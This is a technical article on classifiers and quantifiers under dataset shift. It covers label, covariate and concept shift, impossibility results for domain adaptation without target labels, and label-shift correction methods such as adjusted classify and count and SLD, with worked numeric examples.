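# Classifiers and quantifiers when the labelling function changes and no new labels arrive

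## What it means for the labelling function to change

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a diagnosis to a patient's record. It learns from labelled data, which consists of inputs paired with their correct labels, and people then run it on unlabelled inputs. A quantifier estimates the prevalence of a class in a sample of unlabelled items, which is the share of those items that belong to the class. An epidemiologist tracking an infection through a population usually wants this share rather than a diagnosis for each person.

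The simplest quantifier is classify and count. It runs a classifier over every item in the sample, counts the items that come out positive and divides by the size of the sample. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, write it as

$$\hat{p}_\sigma = \frac{1}{|\sigma|}\sum_{x \in \sigma} h(x)$$

where σ is the sample and h(x) is 1 if the classifier labels item x positive and 0 if it does not. The estimate is right if the classifier makes no mistakes, or if its false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out. Otherwise the classifier's bias passes into the count. Take a classifier that recognises 90% of positive items and wrongly marks 20% of negative ones as positive. Where half the items are positive, classify and count gives 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, which is tolerable. Where only a tenth are positive it gives 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, nearly three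 times the true figure, and the classifier is no worse than it was before.

The labelling function is the rule that assigns the correct label to each input. Classifiers and quantifiers both learn an approximation of this rule from labelled examples collected under one set of conditions, called the source. People then use them under other conditions, called the target, which may be a later year, another hospital or another country. If the rule is different in the target and no new labels arrive, they keep applying their approximation of the old rule.

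### Which part of the distribution changes

Let X stand for an input and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every pairing of the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. That covers a great deal. The finer distinctions come from splitting the joint distribution into two factors, which works in either direction:

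$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

P(X), the input distribution, is how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X), the posterior, is the probability of each label given the input. In the other factorisation, P(Y) gives the class frequencies and P(X|Y) describes what the members of each class look like. The two factorisations are mathematically equivalent, but often one fits the causal order better. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as a case where the input (the cardholder's behaviour) determines the label, and medical diagnosis as a case where the label (the disease) produces the input (the symptoms).

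Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online textbook, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to label cartoons of them. The inputs look different, but what counts as a cat stays the same. Label shift is a change in the class frequencies while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when an illness becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Concept shift is a change in both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y). In its pure form, P(X) stays the same, so the same kinds of input arrive in the same proportions and only their correct labels change.

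| Type of shift | Input distribution | Class frequencies | Inputs within each class | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | changes | same |
| Label shift | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Concept shift, pure form | same | may change | changes | changes |

Some of these cells are stipulations. González and colleagues remark that the literature often leaves them blank, and they enter "changes" for the inputs within each class under covariate shift to keep the categories separate. If two classes do not overlap, a change in their frequencies alters P(X) but neither conditional distribution, so without the stipulation it would count as both label shift and covariate shift. Naming the shift is also more an assumption by the analyst than a finding from the data. Tasche (2023) points out in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that,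 under his assumptions, an analyst cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift from the data alone.

### Why the posterior moves when the meaning does not

The posterior changes under label shift, as the last cell in that row shows. This may seem wrong at first, because what it means to have an illness does not change when the illness merely becomes more common. González and colleagues discuss this intuition and reject it, and a small calculation shows why.

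Suppose that 80% of people with an infection have a cough, and so do 20% of people without it. When a tenth of the population has the infection, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a coughing person has it:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

When four tenths of the population have it, the same formula gives 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. A classifier that picks the likelier label should therefore label the coughing person healthy in the first population and infected in the second. The definition of the infection and the rate at which it produces coughs are the same in both populations. The posterior changed because it depends on how common each class is as well as on what each class looks like. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses the same theorem to correct a classifier's probabilities once the new class frequencies are known.

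The effect depends on how much the classes overlap. If the input fully determines the label, the posterior is 0 or 1 at any prevalence and coincides with the labelling function. The textbook section uses "labeling function" as another name for P(Y|X), which is harmless in that case but misleading when classes overlap, because the posterior can then change while the labelling rule stays the same. A changed posterior is therefore weak evidence of a changed rule. One also has to check whether P(X|Y) has changed.

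### One name, several meanings

Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, among other names, all of which refer to the same thing. "Concept shift" and "concept drift" are more confusing, because different authors attach different conditions to them.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "concept shift" as a replacement for "concept drift" and defined it narrowly. Where inputs cause labels, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not; where labels cause inputs, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) does not. They classed cases where both factors change as "other types", which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, count all four combinations as concept shift and see no reason to think the excluded ones rare. They give the counterexample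 of every measurement moving by the same amount, which changes P(X) and P(Y|X) together. Their argument seems stronger, at least about rarity.

In research on data streams, where items arrive one after another without end, "concept drift" commonly means any change in the distribution over time. This includes a change in P(X) alone, which some authors distinguish as "virtual drift". Webb, Lee and colleagues use "concept shift" for learning a model from one distribution and applying it to another, whichever part differs. A reader who sees a claim that a method "handles concept drift" therefore has to check which parts of the distribution the researchers allowed to change, and quite often the labelling function was not one of them. The word "drift" is most useful for a shift that happens over time, whichever part of the distribution it affects.

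### Three causes

A labelling function can change because somebody revises a definition. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness are one of the textbook's examples. After a revision, a patient may gain or lose a diagnosis even though their record is unchanged. The old records are still usable, since a clinician can relabel them under the new criteria.

The world can also change while the definition stays fixed. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden turn in the economy as a common source of concept shift for lenders. "Default" keeps its meaning, but households with a given income and debt that used to repay now fail to. The same paper also mentions a change of loan policy, which is closer to a revised definition. In the economic case, relabelling the old files would achieve nothing, because their labels remain correct for their period and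 only new outcomes show how borrowers behave now.

In the remaining case the thing that changes is a variable that nobody recorded. Souza and colleagues use the term hidden context for information that is missing from the inputs but matters for the label; the work that authors usually cite for the idea is Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks, as the textbook notes. Imagine a system that receives a picture of a fizzy drink and has to produce the word a local person would use, "soda" or "pop", without any record of the region. Writing Z for the region,

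$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid X)$$

If 90% of the training pictures come from places where everyone says "soda", the posterior for "soda" given the picture alone is 0.9. It falls to 0.3 if only 30% of the pictures the classifier is later used on come from such places, even though every speaker still uses the same word. A labelling rule that also includes the region does not change.

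These causes can produce the same change in P(Y|X), so the taxonomy does not separate them, but they differ in where information about the change might be found. A revised definition is usually written down somewhere. A change in the world may leave traces in other data. A hidden variable is sometimes easy to record once somebody has thought of it.

### Reviews with one to five stars

González and colleagues give an example of concept shift in its pure form. They took Amazon reviews of books and electronics, each rated from one to five stars by its author, and drew samples in which each rating makes up 20% of the data. A cut point then divides the ratings into two classes. Suppose that "positive" at first means three stars or more, and that someone later raises the cut point to four. The classifier receives only the text of the review.

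Raising the threshold for "positive" from three stars to four doesn't change the texts, so P(X) stays the same. The prevalence of positive reviews falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The contents of both classes also change, because the three-star reviews, which made up a third of the positive class, become negative. For any text, the probability of "positive" falls by exactly the probability that a review with that text has three stars, so it falls a lot for lukewarm reviews and hardly at all for ecstatic ones.

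To see what this does to a model, assume for simplicity that the text always gives the rating away and that the classifier learned the old rule perfectly. It is now wrong about every three-star review, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 80%. Classify and count still gives 0.6, where the truth is 0.4. Compare a label shift that lowers the prevalence by the same amount. Keep the old definition and let negative reviews become more common, without altering the mix of ratings inside either class:

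| Situation | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | True prevalence | Classify and count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: positive from 3 stars | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New definition: positive from 4 stars | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Label shift: positive from 3 stars | 30% | 30% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The perfect classifier makes no errors under the label shift, but it misclassifies some examples once the definition changes. González and colleagues used this design to measure how actual quantifiers behave when the cut point moves.

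The experiment uses equal shares of each star rating for convenience. Of all the book reviews in the dataset, 58.2% have five stars and only 9.4% have three, so the same change of definition would lower the prevalence by about nine percentage points instead of twenty. The damage from a revision depends on how many items lie between the old boundary and the new one.

### What "robust" can mean

People who call a model robust to this kind of change may mean any of four properties, and evidence that it has one is little help in judging whether it has the others.

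The most demanding requirement is that the model stay accurate without being modified. No fixed classifier can meet it in the star example, because any label it gives a three-star review is wrong under one of the two definitions. A fixed model can be accurate in both source and target only if few inputs change label or if the inputs contain some cue about which rule applies.

A weaker claim is that the system adapts by using unlabelled target inputs to revise its outputs. Label shift permits this under suitable conditions, because a change in class frequencies also changes P(X). *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way.

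Robustness can also mean that there is a provable limit on how much worse a model gets. If P(X) is unchanged and the old and new rules disagree on at most 20% of items, the error rate of any fixed classifier rises by at most 20 percentage points. This bound is easy to prove, but using it requires knowing, from something other than the unlabelled data, how much the rule can have changed.

Finally, a system may detect the change and raise an alarm, leaving the repair to people. Souza and colleagues divide detectors by whether labels keep arriving. A detector can monitor the error rate if they do, but otherwise it compares the distribution of recent data with that of older data. This comparison can raise false alarms. In their example about fish behaviour, any statistical test detects a steady change in water temperature, even though the change may be too small to affect what the fish do. The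 comparison can also miss a change that matters. When the bar for a positive review rises from three stars to four, the distribution of the texts stays the same, so a detector that compares texts has no change to detect, even though one label in five is wrong.

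## Why unlabelled data cannot reveal an arbitrary change

Moving the cut point for the star ratings does not change the texts, so no detector, however good, can reveal the move by analysing them. A short proof shows this and also gives a minimum error for classifiers and quantifiers.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose that the target could be either of two worlds, A and B. The input distribution P(X) is the same in both, but their labelling functions differ on a set of inputs D, which has total probability r. Somebody trains a system on labelled source data, which are the same whichever world the target turns out to be, and then gives it n unlabelled target inputs, drawn independently. In both worlds the probability of drawing a particular sample is

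$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2)\cdots P(x_n)$$

The labelling function does not appear in this product, so anything the system computes from the sample has the same distribution in A as in B, even if the computation uses random numbers.

Take a test that should raise an alarm in B and stay silent in A. If it raises an alarm with probability a in one world, it does so with probability a in the other. Its false alarm rate is a and its miss rate is 1 − a, so when the two worlds are equally likely it is wrong half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, restate this result for image categories whose definitions change.)

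Now take a classifier h. On any input in D the two labelling functions give different labels, so the label that h gives is wrong in at least one world. Adding this up over D gives

$$\mathrm{err}_A(h) + \mathrm{err}_B(h) \ge r$$

and the larger of the two errors is at least r/2. A method that adapts to the sample may produce a different classifier each time, but the inequality holds for each of them and so also for their average. The average is over the same distribution in both worlds, so the expected error is at least r/2 in one of them.

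For a quantifier, let the true prevalences be $p_A$ and $p_B$, and let the estimate be $\hat{p}$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|\hat{p} - p_A| + |\hat{p} - p_B| \ge |p_A - p_B|$$

so in one world the estimate is off by at least half the gap in prevalence. The gap is at most r, and it equals r when every input in D changes label in the same direction. If as many inputs become positive as become negative, the gap is zero. A quantifier can then stay right although the classifier inside it is wrong about every input in D.

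In the star example, D consists of the three-star reviews, so r = 0.2, and the prevalence is 0.6 under one cut point and 0.4 under the other. Both bounds are therefore 0.1, and both can be attained, at least if the rating can always be determined from the text. A classifier that labels each three-star review by a fair coin toss has an expected error of 0.1 under either cut point, and a quantifier that always returns 0.5 is off by 0.1 under either. In the actual book reviews, 9.4% have three stars, so both bounds fall to 0.047.

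Neither bound depends on the sample size. A billion unlabelled review texts give no more information about the cut point than ten do, whereas in ordinary statistics more data reduce the error. The proof also assumes nothing about the model, so the same limit applies to larger models.

The proof compares two candidate targets, A and B, rather than the target and the source, whose inputs may look quite different. Telling A from B requires either information that differs between them, such as a few target labels or a written definition, or an assumption that rules one of them out. Label shift is such an assumption, since it does not allow the contents of the classes to change.

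### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

Researchers call the general problem domain adaptation: training on labelled source data for use on a target with few labels or none. Its best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Let H be the set of classifiers that a learning method can choose from, and write $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ for the error rates of a classifier h in the source and the target. Then for every h in H,

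$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,[R_S(h') + R_T(h')]$$

The middle term measures how far apart the two input distributions are. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some region of inputs, and $d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of such a region. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it, in practice by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better that classifier does, the larger the divergence. The finite-sample bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

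Let h* be the classifier with the smallest joint error. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is higher in the target than in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

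In the star example, the old classifier has no source error and the divergence is zero. Every classifier mislabels each three-star review under exactly one of the two cut points, so its source and target errors sum to at least 0.2. The old classifier's errors sum to exactly 0.2, so λ = r = 0.2. The bound on its target error is therefore 0 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, which equals its actual target error.

If the cut point had not moved, λ would have been 0 and the unlabelled data would have been the same, so no estimate of λ from those data can be right in both cases. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) find a term of this kind in most of the bounds they collect in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, and they remark that quantifying it usually takes at least some labelled target data. The bound cannot show that λ is small, but it is still useful to someone who has other reasons to think so.

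### Failure with the labelling function unchanged

An algorithm without target labels can fail even when the labelling function stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions: the input distributions are similar, some classifier in H has a low error in both source and target, and the shift is a covariate shift, so that P(Y|X) is the same in both. It proves that if either of the first two is missing, no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two hold.

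However small λ must be, there are source and target input distributions on which every learning algorithm can fail badly. With these distributions, for every algorithm and every pair of sample sizes, there is a labelling function, common to source and target, that gives the algorithm a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The theorem for a small divergence has the same form.

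Suppose the source and target inputs do not overlap. Let inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let H contain the threshold rules, which assign label 1 to inputs below a threshold and label 0 to inputs above it. All the source inputs lie below 0.1 and have label 1. All the target inputs lie above 0.9, and their labels are either all 1 or all 0. A threshold at 1 classifies every source and target input correctly in the first case, and a threshold at 0.5 does so in the second, so λ is zero in both. The learner has to guess between them because it sees the same labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs in each case.

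The other theorem is more surprising, because the input distributions can look almost identical. In an example that Redko and colleagues retell, source and target points alternate at even intervals along a line. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point the label 1. No point belongs to both sets, so one labelling function covers both, and this is formally a covariate shift. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly equal shares of the source and target points, so the divergence can be made arbitrarily small by spacing the points finely enough. Yet the best threshold rule for the source labels everything 0 and gets nearly every target point wrong. λ is close to 1 even though the divergence is close to 0.

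These examples repeat the earlier proof in a different setting. Two labelling functions can agree wherever the source has inputs and disagree where the target has them. A learner without target labels is in the same position whether we call this a changed rule or an unchanged rule that the source data never revealed. Covariate shift is also not necessary. Redko and colleagues point out that a small divergence and a small λ together suffice, and assuming an unchanged labelling function then adds nothing.

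The usual remedy for covariate shift is reweighting, in which source examples that resemble the target count for more in training. Here too the theory gives reason for caution. Take threshold rules again, with source inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and target inputs spread evenly from 0.9 to 1. The source label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth. Reweighting discards everything below 0.9, so the learner sees only examples with the label 1 and moves the threshold to 1. Whether this is a good idea depends on the target labels:

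| Correct label of the target inputs | Target error with the source threshold | Target error after reweighting | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the source | 100% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0, because the rule changed there | 0% | 100% | 0.1 |

A learner receives the same data in both rows. Reweighting rescues the classifier in one and ruins it in the other, and λ is smaller in the case where it does the damage. (The survey prints the target label in the second case as 1, but the error rates it gives come out only if the label is 0.)

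### When the information exists but takes too much data

In the cases so far, no amount of unlabelled data would have been enough. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a milder difficulty. They keep the labelling function fixed and make strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, including that a small set of classifiers contains one that makes no errors in the target. Even so, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

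Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, restate the result as a formula. Suppose that every group of inputs is at least half as probable in the source as in the target, so that the source covers the target well. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, ε the target error that one is willing to accept, and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. No algorithm succeeds on all such problems if the labelled and unlabelled examples together number fewer than

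$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta))\,|X|} - 2$$

With ε = δ = 0.1 and 40 yes-or-no answers per input, this comes to about 812,000 examples. With 80 answers per input, it is about 850 billion.

The proof uses a puzzle in which the possible inputs are split at random into a left and a right half. The learner gets a sample from each half, then a third sample drawn entirely from one of them, and must say which half the third came from. It can only guess until the third sample repeats an input from the first two, and repeats are rare when the set of inputs is large. The puzzle becomes a domain adaptation problem if the left inputs are labelled 0 and the right inputs 1, the source contains both halves, and the target contains only one. The correct target classifier then gives every input the same label, and the learner has to work out which.

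Here enough data do solve the problem, and most of them can be unlabelled. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which the labelled source sample needs to be only its usual size, which depends on the complexity of the set of classifiers, and unlabelled target inputs make up the rest. Unlabelled data can even be necessary. Suppose a classifier must be a straight line dividing the plane, and the source has three points in a row, labelled 1, 0 and 1. No line classifies all three correctly. If the target contains only the middle point and one outer point, some line is perfect, but a learner has to see target inputs to know which outer point it can misclassify. The target inputs show where the classifier needs to be accurate but give no information about the correct labels, which in this example are already known from the source.

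### Making the inputs look alike

A popular family of methods is designed to reduce the bound by transforming the inputs. A neural network maps each input to a set of numbers, its features, and is trained to give these features the same distribution in source and target. In the standard version, a second network learns to distinguish source features from target features, while the first learns to produce features that the second cannot distinguish. A classifier also learns to predict the source labels from the features. If both parts of the training succeed, the source error and the divergence are near zero, and only λ remains in the bound.

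Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a small counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 if they lie above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 if they lie below 1.5. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is right everywhere, so λ starts at zero. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the features match perfectly. But the source label is now 1 in the upper half of the interval and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any classifier on these features is wrong about each value in exactly one of the two domains, so its source and target errors sum to 1, and a classifier with no source error gets every target input wrong.

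This is the two-world argument with r = 1, except that the method created the disagreement. The correct label of every input stayed the same, but the alignment put inputs with opposite labels in the same place and discarded the information that distinguished them. As a result, λ rose from 0 to 1 without changing any quantity that the training procedure monitors.

Zhao and colleagues also offer an upper bound that replaces λ with the distance between the two labelling functions:

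$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d + \min\{E_S|f_S - f_T|,\; E_T|f_S - f_T|\}$$

Here d is another divergence between the input distributions, f_S and f_T are the labelling functions, and the last term is the average difference between them over source inputs or over target inputs, whichever average is smaller. In the star example this term is 0.2, the same as λ. This version is easier to interpret because the change in the labelling function appears in it directly, but estimating the term still requires target labels. The inequality also requires H to contain the labelling functions, a condition the theorem omits. Without that condition, the alternating points are a counterexample, because the target error is nearly 1 even though the source error is zero, the divergence is tiny and the labelling function does not change.

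Their lower bound concerns class frequencies. Let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. If the class frequencies of source and target are at least as far apart as their feature distributions, and the same classifier serves both, then

$$R_S + R_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{features})\bigr)^2$$

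The bound is easy to explain when the features match perfectly, because the classifier then predicts positives at the same rate in source and target. If the true rates differ, it must make errors in at least one of them. But the bound is loose. For prevalences of 0.6 and 0.4 and perfectly matched features, it gives a joint error of at least 0.015, while the argument about predicted rates gives at least 0.2. In the paper's counterexample, half of the inputs are positive in both source and target, so the bound is zero even though the joint error is 1. The bound can reflect a change in the class frequencies, but not a change in the labelling function that leaves those frequencies the same.

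Zhao and colleagues also trained such a system on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, whose class frequencies differ. In the four pairings they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although the decline could have other causes.

### Whether these are only worst cases

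The impossibility theorems show that for any algorithm, there is a labelling function on which it fails. One can object that this function is chosen to make the algorithm fail. Real changes are not chosen that way, and on most days the labelling function does not change at all.

The two-world proof does not depend on an adversary, however. Its two worlds can be a shop that has moved its cut point and a shop that has not. The objection does introduce a prior probability. Suppose past experience suggests a 5% chance that the cut point has moved. Keeping the old classifier is then the sensible choice, because its expected error is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for tossing a coin for every three-star review. But the unlabelled texts are equally probable under both cut points, so by Bayes' theorem even a million of them leave the probability at 5%. The prior has to come from another source,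 and if the cut point has moved, the old classifier's error is still 0.2.

Real changes in the labelling function usually alter P(X) too. An economic crisis, for example, changes who applies for loans as well as who repays them. The shift in the inputs can help reveal the change in the labels, but only if we know how the two are related. In the reweighting example, the inputs shifted a lot, but the data were still compatible with two opposite sets of target labels.

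Pagnoni and colleagues direct a more technical criticism at the sample-size result. In the puzzle about the two halves, the label of an input that the learner has not yet seen is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning such labels is hopeless on a large set even if source and target are identical, so in their view the example tells us little about the cost of a shift. The interesting question is what happens to problems that were learnable to begin with. For these they prove a reassuring result. Suppose that no input is more than w times as probable in the target as in the source, and that the labelling function is the same in both. The set of inputs on which a classifier errs is then also the same, and its probability can grow by a factor of at most w:

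$$R_T(h) \le w\,R_S(h)$$

Someone who wants a target error of 5% with w = 2 can therefore train until the source error is 2.5%. This takes more data, but the increase is polynomial in w. The polynomial could have a high degree, so a shift might still require orders of magnitude more data. Under further assumptions, the increase can be reduced to the square of w by keeping each source example with a probability proportional to how much more common it is in the target.

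The criticism is right about learnable problems, but the earlier theorem still stands. Ben-David and Urner assumed that a simple classifier is perfect in the target, whereas Pagnoni and colleagues need a learnable class to contain the labelling functions of both the source and the target. In the puzzle, a constant label is perfect for the target but wrong for half of the source, so the puzzle satisfies only the first assumption.

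This reassurance does not apply when the labelling function changes. When the shop raises its cut point, the old classifier's error rises from 0 to 0.2, because the set of inputs on which it errs has changed. The inequality would wrongly imply that the classifier is as accurate as before, since the texts keep their distribution and w is 1.

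## Changes that unlabelled data can correct

An assumption about the form of the change can substitute for target labels. If the assumption leaves only one candidate target, the target is identifiable, and an algorithm can compute its prevalence or posterior from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. P denotes probabilities in the source and Q those in the target.

### Label shift: correcting the count

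Under label shift, Q(X|Y) equals P(X|Y). In *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) consider this assumption reasonable when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

Let p be the unknown prevalence in the target, and let h be any classifier trained on the source. The items that h labels positive are true positives or false positives, so

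$$Q(h=1) = p\,Q(h=1 \mid Y=1) + (1-p)\,Q(h=1 \mid Y=0) = p \cdot \mathrm{tpr} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{fpr}$$

Here tpr, the true positive rate, is the share of positive source items that h labels positive, and fpr, the false positive rate, is the share of negative source items that it labels positive. The second equality is where label shift comes in: if the members of each class look the same in source and target, h labels them positive at the same rates. Solving for p gives adjusted classify and count:

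$$p = \frac{Q(h=1) - \mathrm{fpr}}{\mathrm{tpr} - \mathrm{fpr}}$$

Take again the classifier that recognises 90% of positive items and wrongly marks 20% of negative ones as positive. Where a tenth of the items are positive, classify and count gives 0.27, which the adjustment turns into (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.10. Where half are positive, classify and count gives 0.55, and the adjustment turns this into (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.50. In *Fisher Consistency for Prior Probability Shift*, Tasche (2017) dates the formula to the 1960s at the latest and shows that it is Fisher consistent under label shift, which means that it returns the exact prevalence when applied to the whole population instead of a sample.

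Dividing by tpr − fpr magnifies sampling noise. With 200 items and a true prevalence of 0.1, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.045 for this classifier, even if its error rates are known exactly. For a weak classifier with a tpr of 0.55 and an fpr of 0.45, it is about 0.35, which makes the estimate useless even though the formula is still correct. The estimate can also fall below 0 or above 1. If only 17% of a sample comes out positive, the formula gives (0.17 − 0.20) / 0.70 = −0.04. Tasche lists three possible reasons, which are poor estimates of the error rates, too little training data for the classifier's scores, and a shift that is not a label shift. A slightly negative estimate from a small sample is probably just noise, but a strongly negative one from a large sample is evidence against the assumption of label shift.

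The same reasoning works for more than two classes. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes the usual version, which starts from the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often each predicted label occurs with each true label in the source. Multiplying this matrix by the unknown ratios Q(y)/P(y) gives the frequencies of the predicted labels in the target. If the matrix is invertible, multiplying those frequencies by its inverse recovers the ratios.

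### The expectation-maximisation method

Adjusted classify and count uses only the classifier's decisions. A method by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, known as SLD after their initials, uses its probabilities. It starts from a guess at the target class frequencies, normally those of the source, and alternates between two steps. The expectation step recalculates the posterior of every target item $x_i$ as if the current guess were right:

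$$Q^{(t)}(y \mid x_i) = \frac{\dfrac{Q^{(t)}(y)}{P(y)}\,P(y \mid x_i)}{\sum_z \dfrac{Q^{(t)}(z)}{P(z)}\,P(z \mid x_i)}$$

The maximisation step takes the average of these posteriors over the n target items as the next guess:

$$Q^{(t+1)}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q^{(t)}(y \mid x_i)$$

The infection in the earlier example produces a cough in 80% of infected people and 20% of others. In the source, a tenth of the population has it, and the posterior is 0.31 for people who cough and 0.03 for people who do not. In the target, 44% of people cough, so the average posterior is 0.44 × 0.31 + 0.56 × 0.03 ≈ 0.15, and SLD raises its prevalence estimate from 0.10 to 0.15. The next two rounds give 0.21 and 0.26, and the sequence converges to 0.40. This is the true prevalence, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Adjusted classify and count, with the cough as the classifier, gives the same answer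 in one step: (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.40. SLD also returns the corrected posteriors, so it corrects the classifier as well as the prevalence estimate.

SLD's expectation step applies Bayes' theorem. For a given input, P(y|x)/P(y) is proportional to P(x|y), so multiplying it by the target frequency Q(y) and normalising gives the target posterior only if Q(x|y) equals P(x|y). SLD therefore needs the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same, for much the same reason as adjusted classify and count, which reuses the error rates from the source. If infected people stop coughing because the virus has mutated, both methods will give lower estimates of how many people are infected.

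SLD also requires the source posteriors to be correct. Zhang and colleagues call this complete calibration and note that neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose a classifier gives people who cough a 0.50 probability of infection instead of 0.31, and everyone else 0.01 instead of 0.03. If nothing has changed and a tenth of the population is still infected, SLD converges to 0.19, while adjusted classify and count gives 0.10 because it never uses the probabilities. With good calibration, SLD tends to be the more accurate method, as in earlier comparisons that Zhang and colleagues cite. Their own variant updates the class frequencies one item at a time and uses only each item's most probable label, so a weaker form of calibration is enough.

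### When the inputs shift as well

Suppose a laboratory test for an infection has three possible results. Half of the source population is infected, compared with a fifth of the target population. The laboratory has also switched to a cheaper version of the test, which is inconclusive twice as often.

| Result | Infected, source | Not infected, source | Infected, target | Not infected, target | Everyone, target |
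|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 15% | 40% | 10% | 16% |
| Inconclusive | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Low | 15% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 34% |

The distribution of results within each class has changed, so this is not a label shift. The true prevalence is 0.20, but adjusted classify and count gives 0.02 if the classifier counts only high results as positive, and 0.58 if it counts inconclusive ones too. Tasche recommends comparing the estimates from different classifiers, because under label shift they should all agree apart from sampling noise.

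SLD, however, returns exactly 0.20. In both source and target, a high result is four times as likely for infected people as for others, an inconclusive one is equally likely for both groups, and a low one is a quarter as likely for infected people. Tasche proves that SLD needs only these ratios to stay the same, a condition he calls an invariant density ratio. He also gives an example in which a slight change in the ratios makes SLD wrong.

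The change of test is a case of factorizable joint shift, in which the probability of each pairing of input and label is multiplied by one factor that depends on the input and another that depends on the label:

$$Q(x,y) = a(x)\,b(y)\,P(x,y)$$

This assumption, proposed by He and colleagues, generalises both covariate shift, where b is constant, and label shift, where a is constant. Dong and colleagues later observed that every shift satisfying it amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. This makes the assumption more plausible, because a new population can easily differ in both respects.

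Unlabelled target data do not identify it, however. Let β = b(1)/b(0). Dividing Q(x,1) by Q(x,0) cancels a(x), so for every input

$$\frac{Q(Y=1 \mid x)}{Q(Y=0 \mid x)} = \beta\,\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)}$$

All the posterior odds change by the same factor β. For any β, some a(x) makes the input distribution match the target exactly. In the example, β = 1/4 gives a prevalence of 0.20, β = 1 gives 0.45 and β = 4 gives 0.72. All three fit the observed test results perfectly, as does any other prevalence strictly between 0 and 1.

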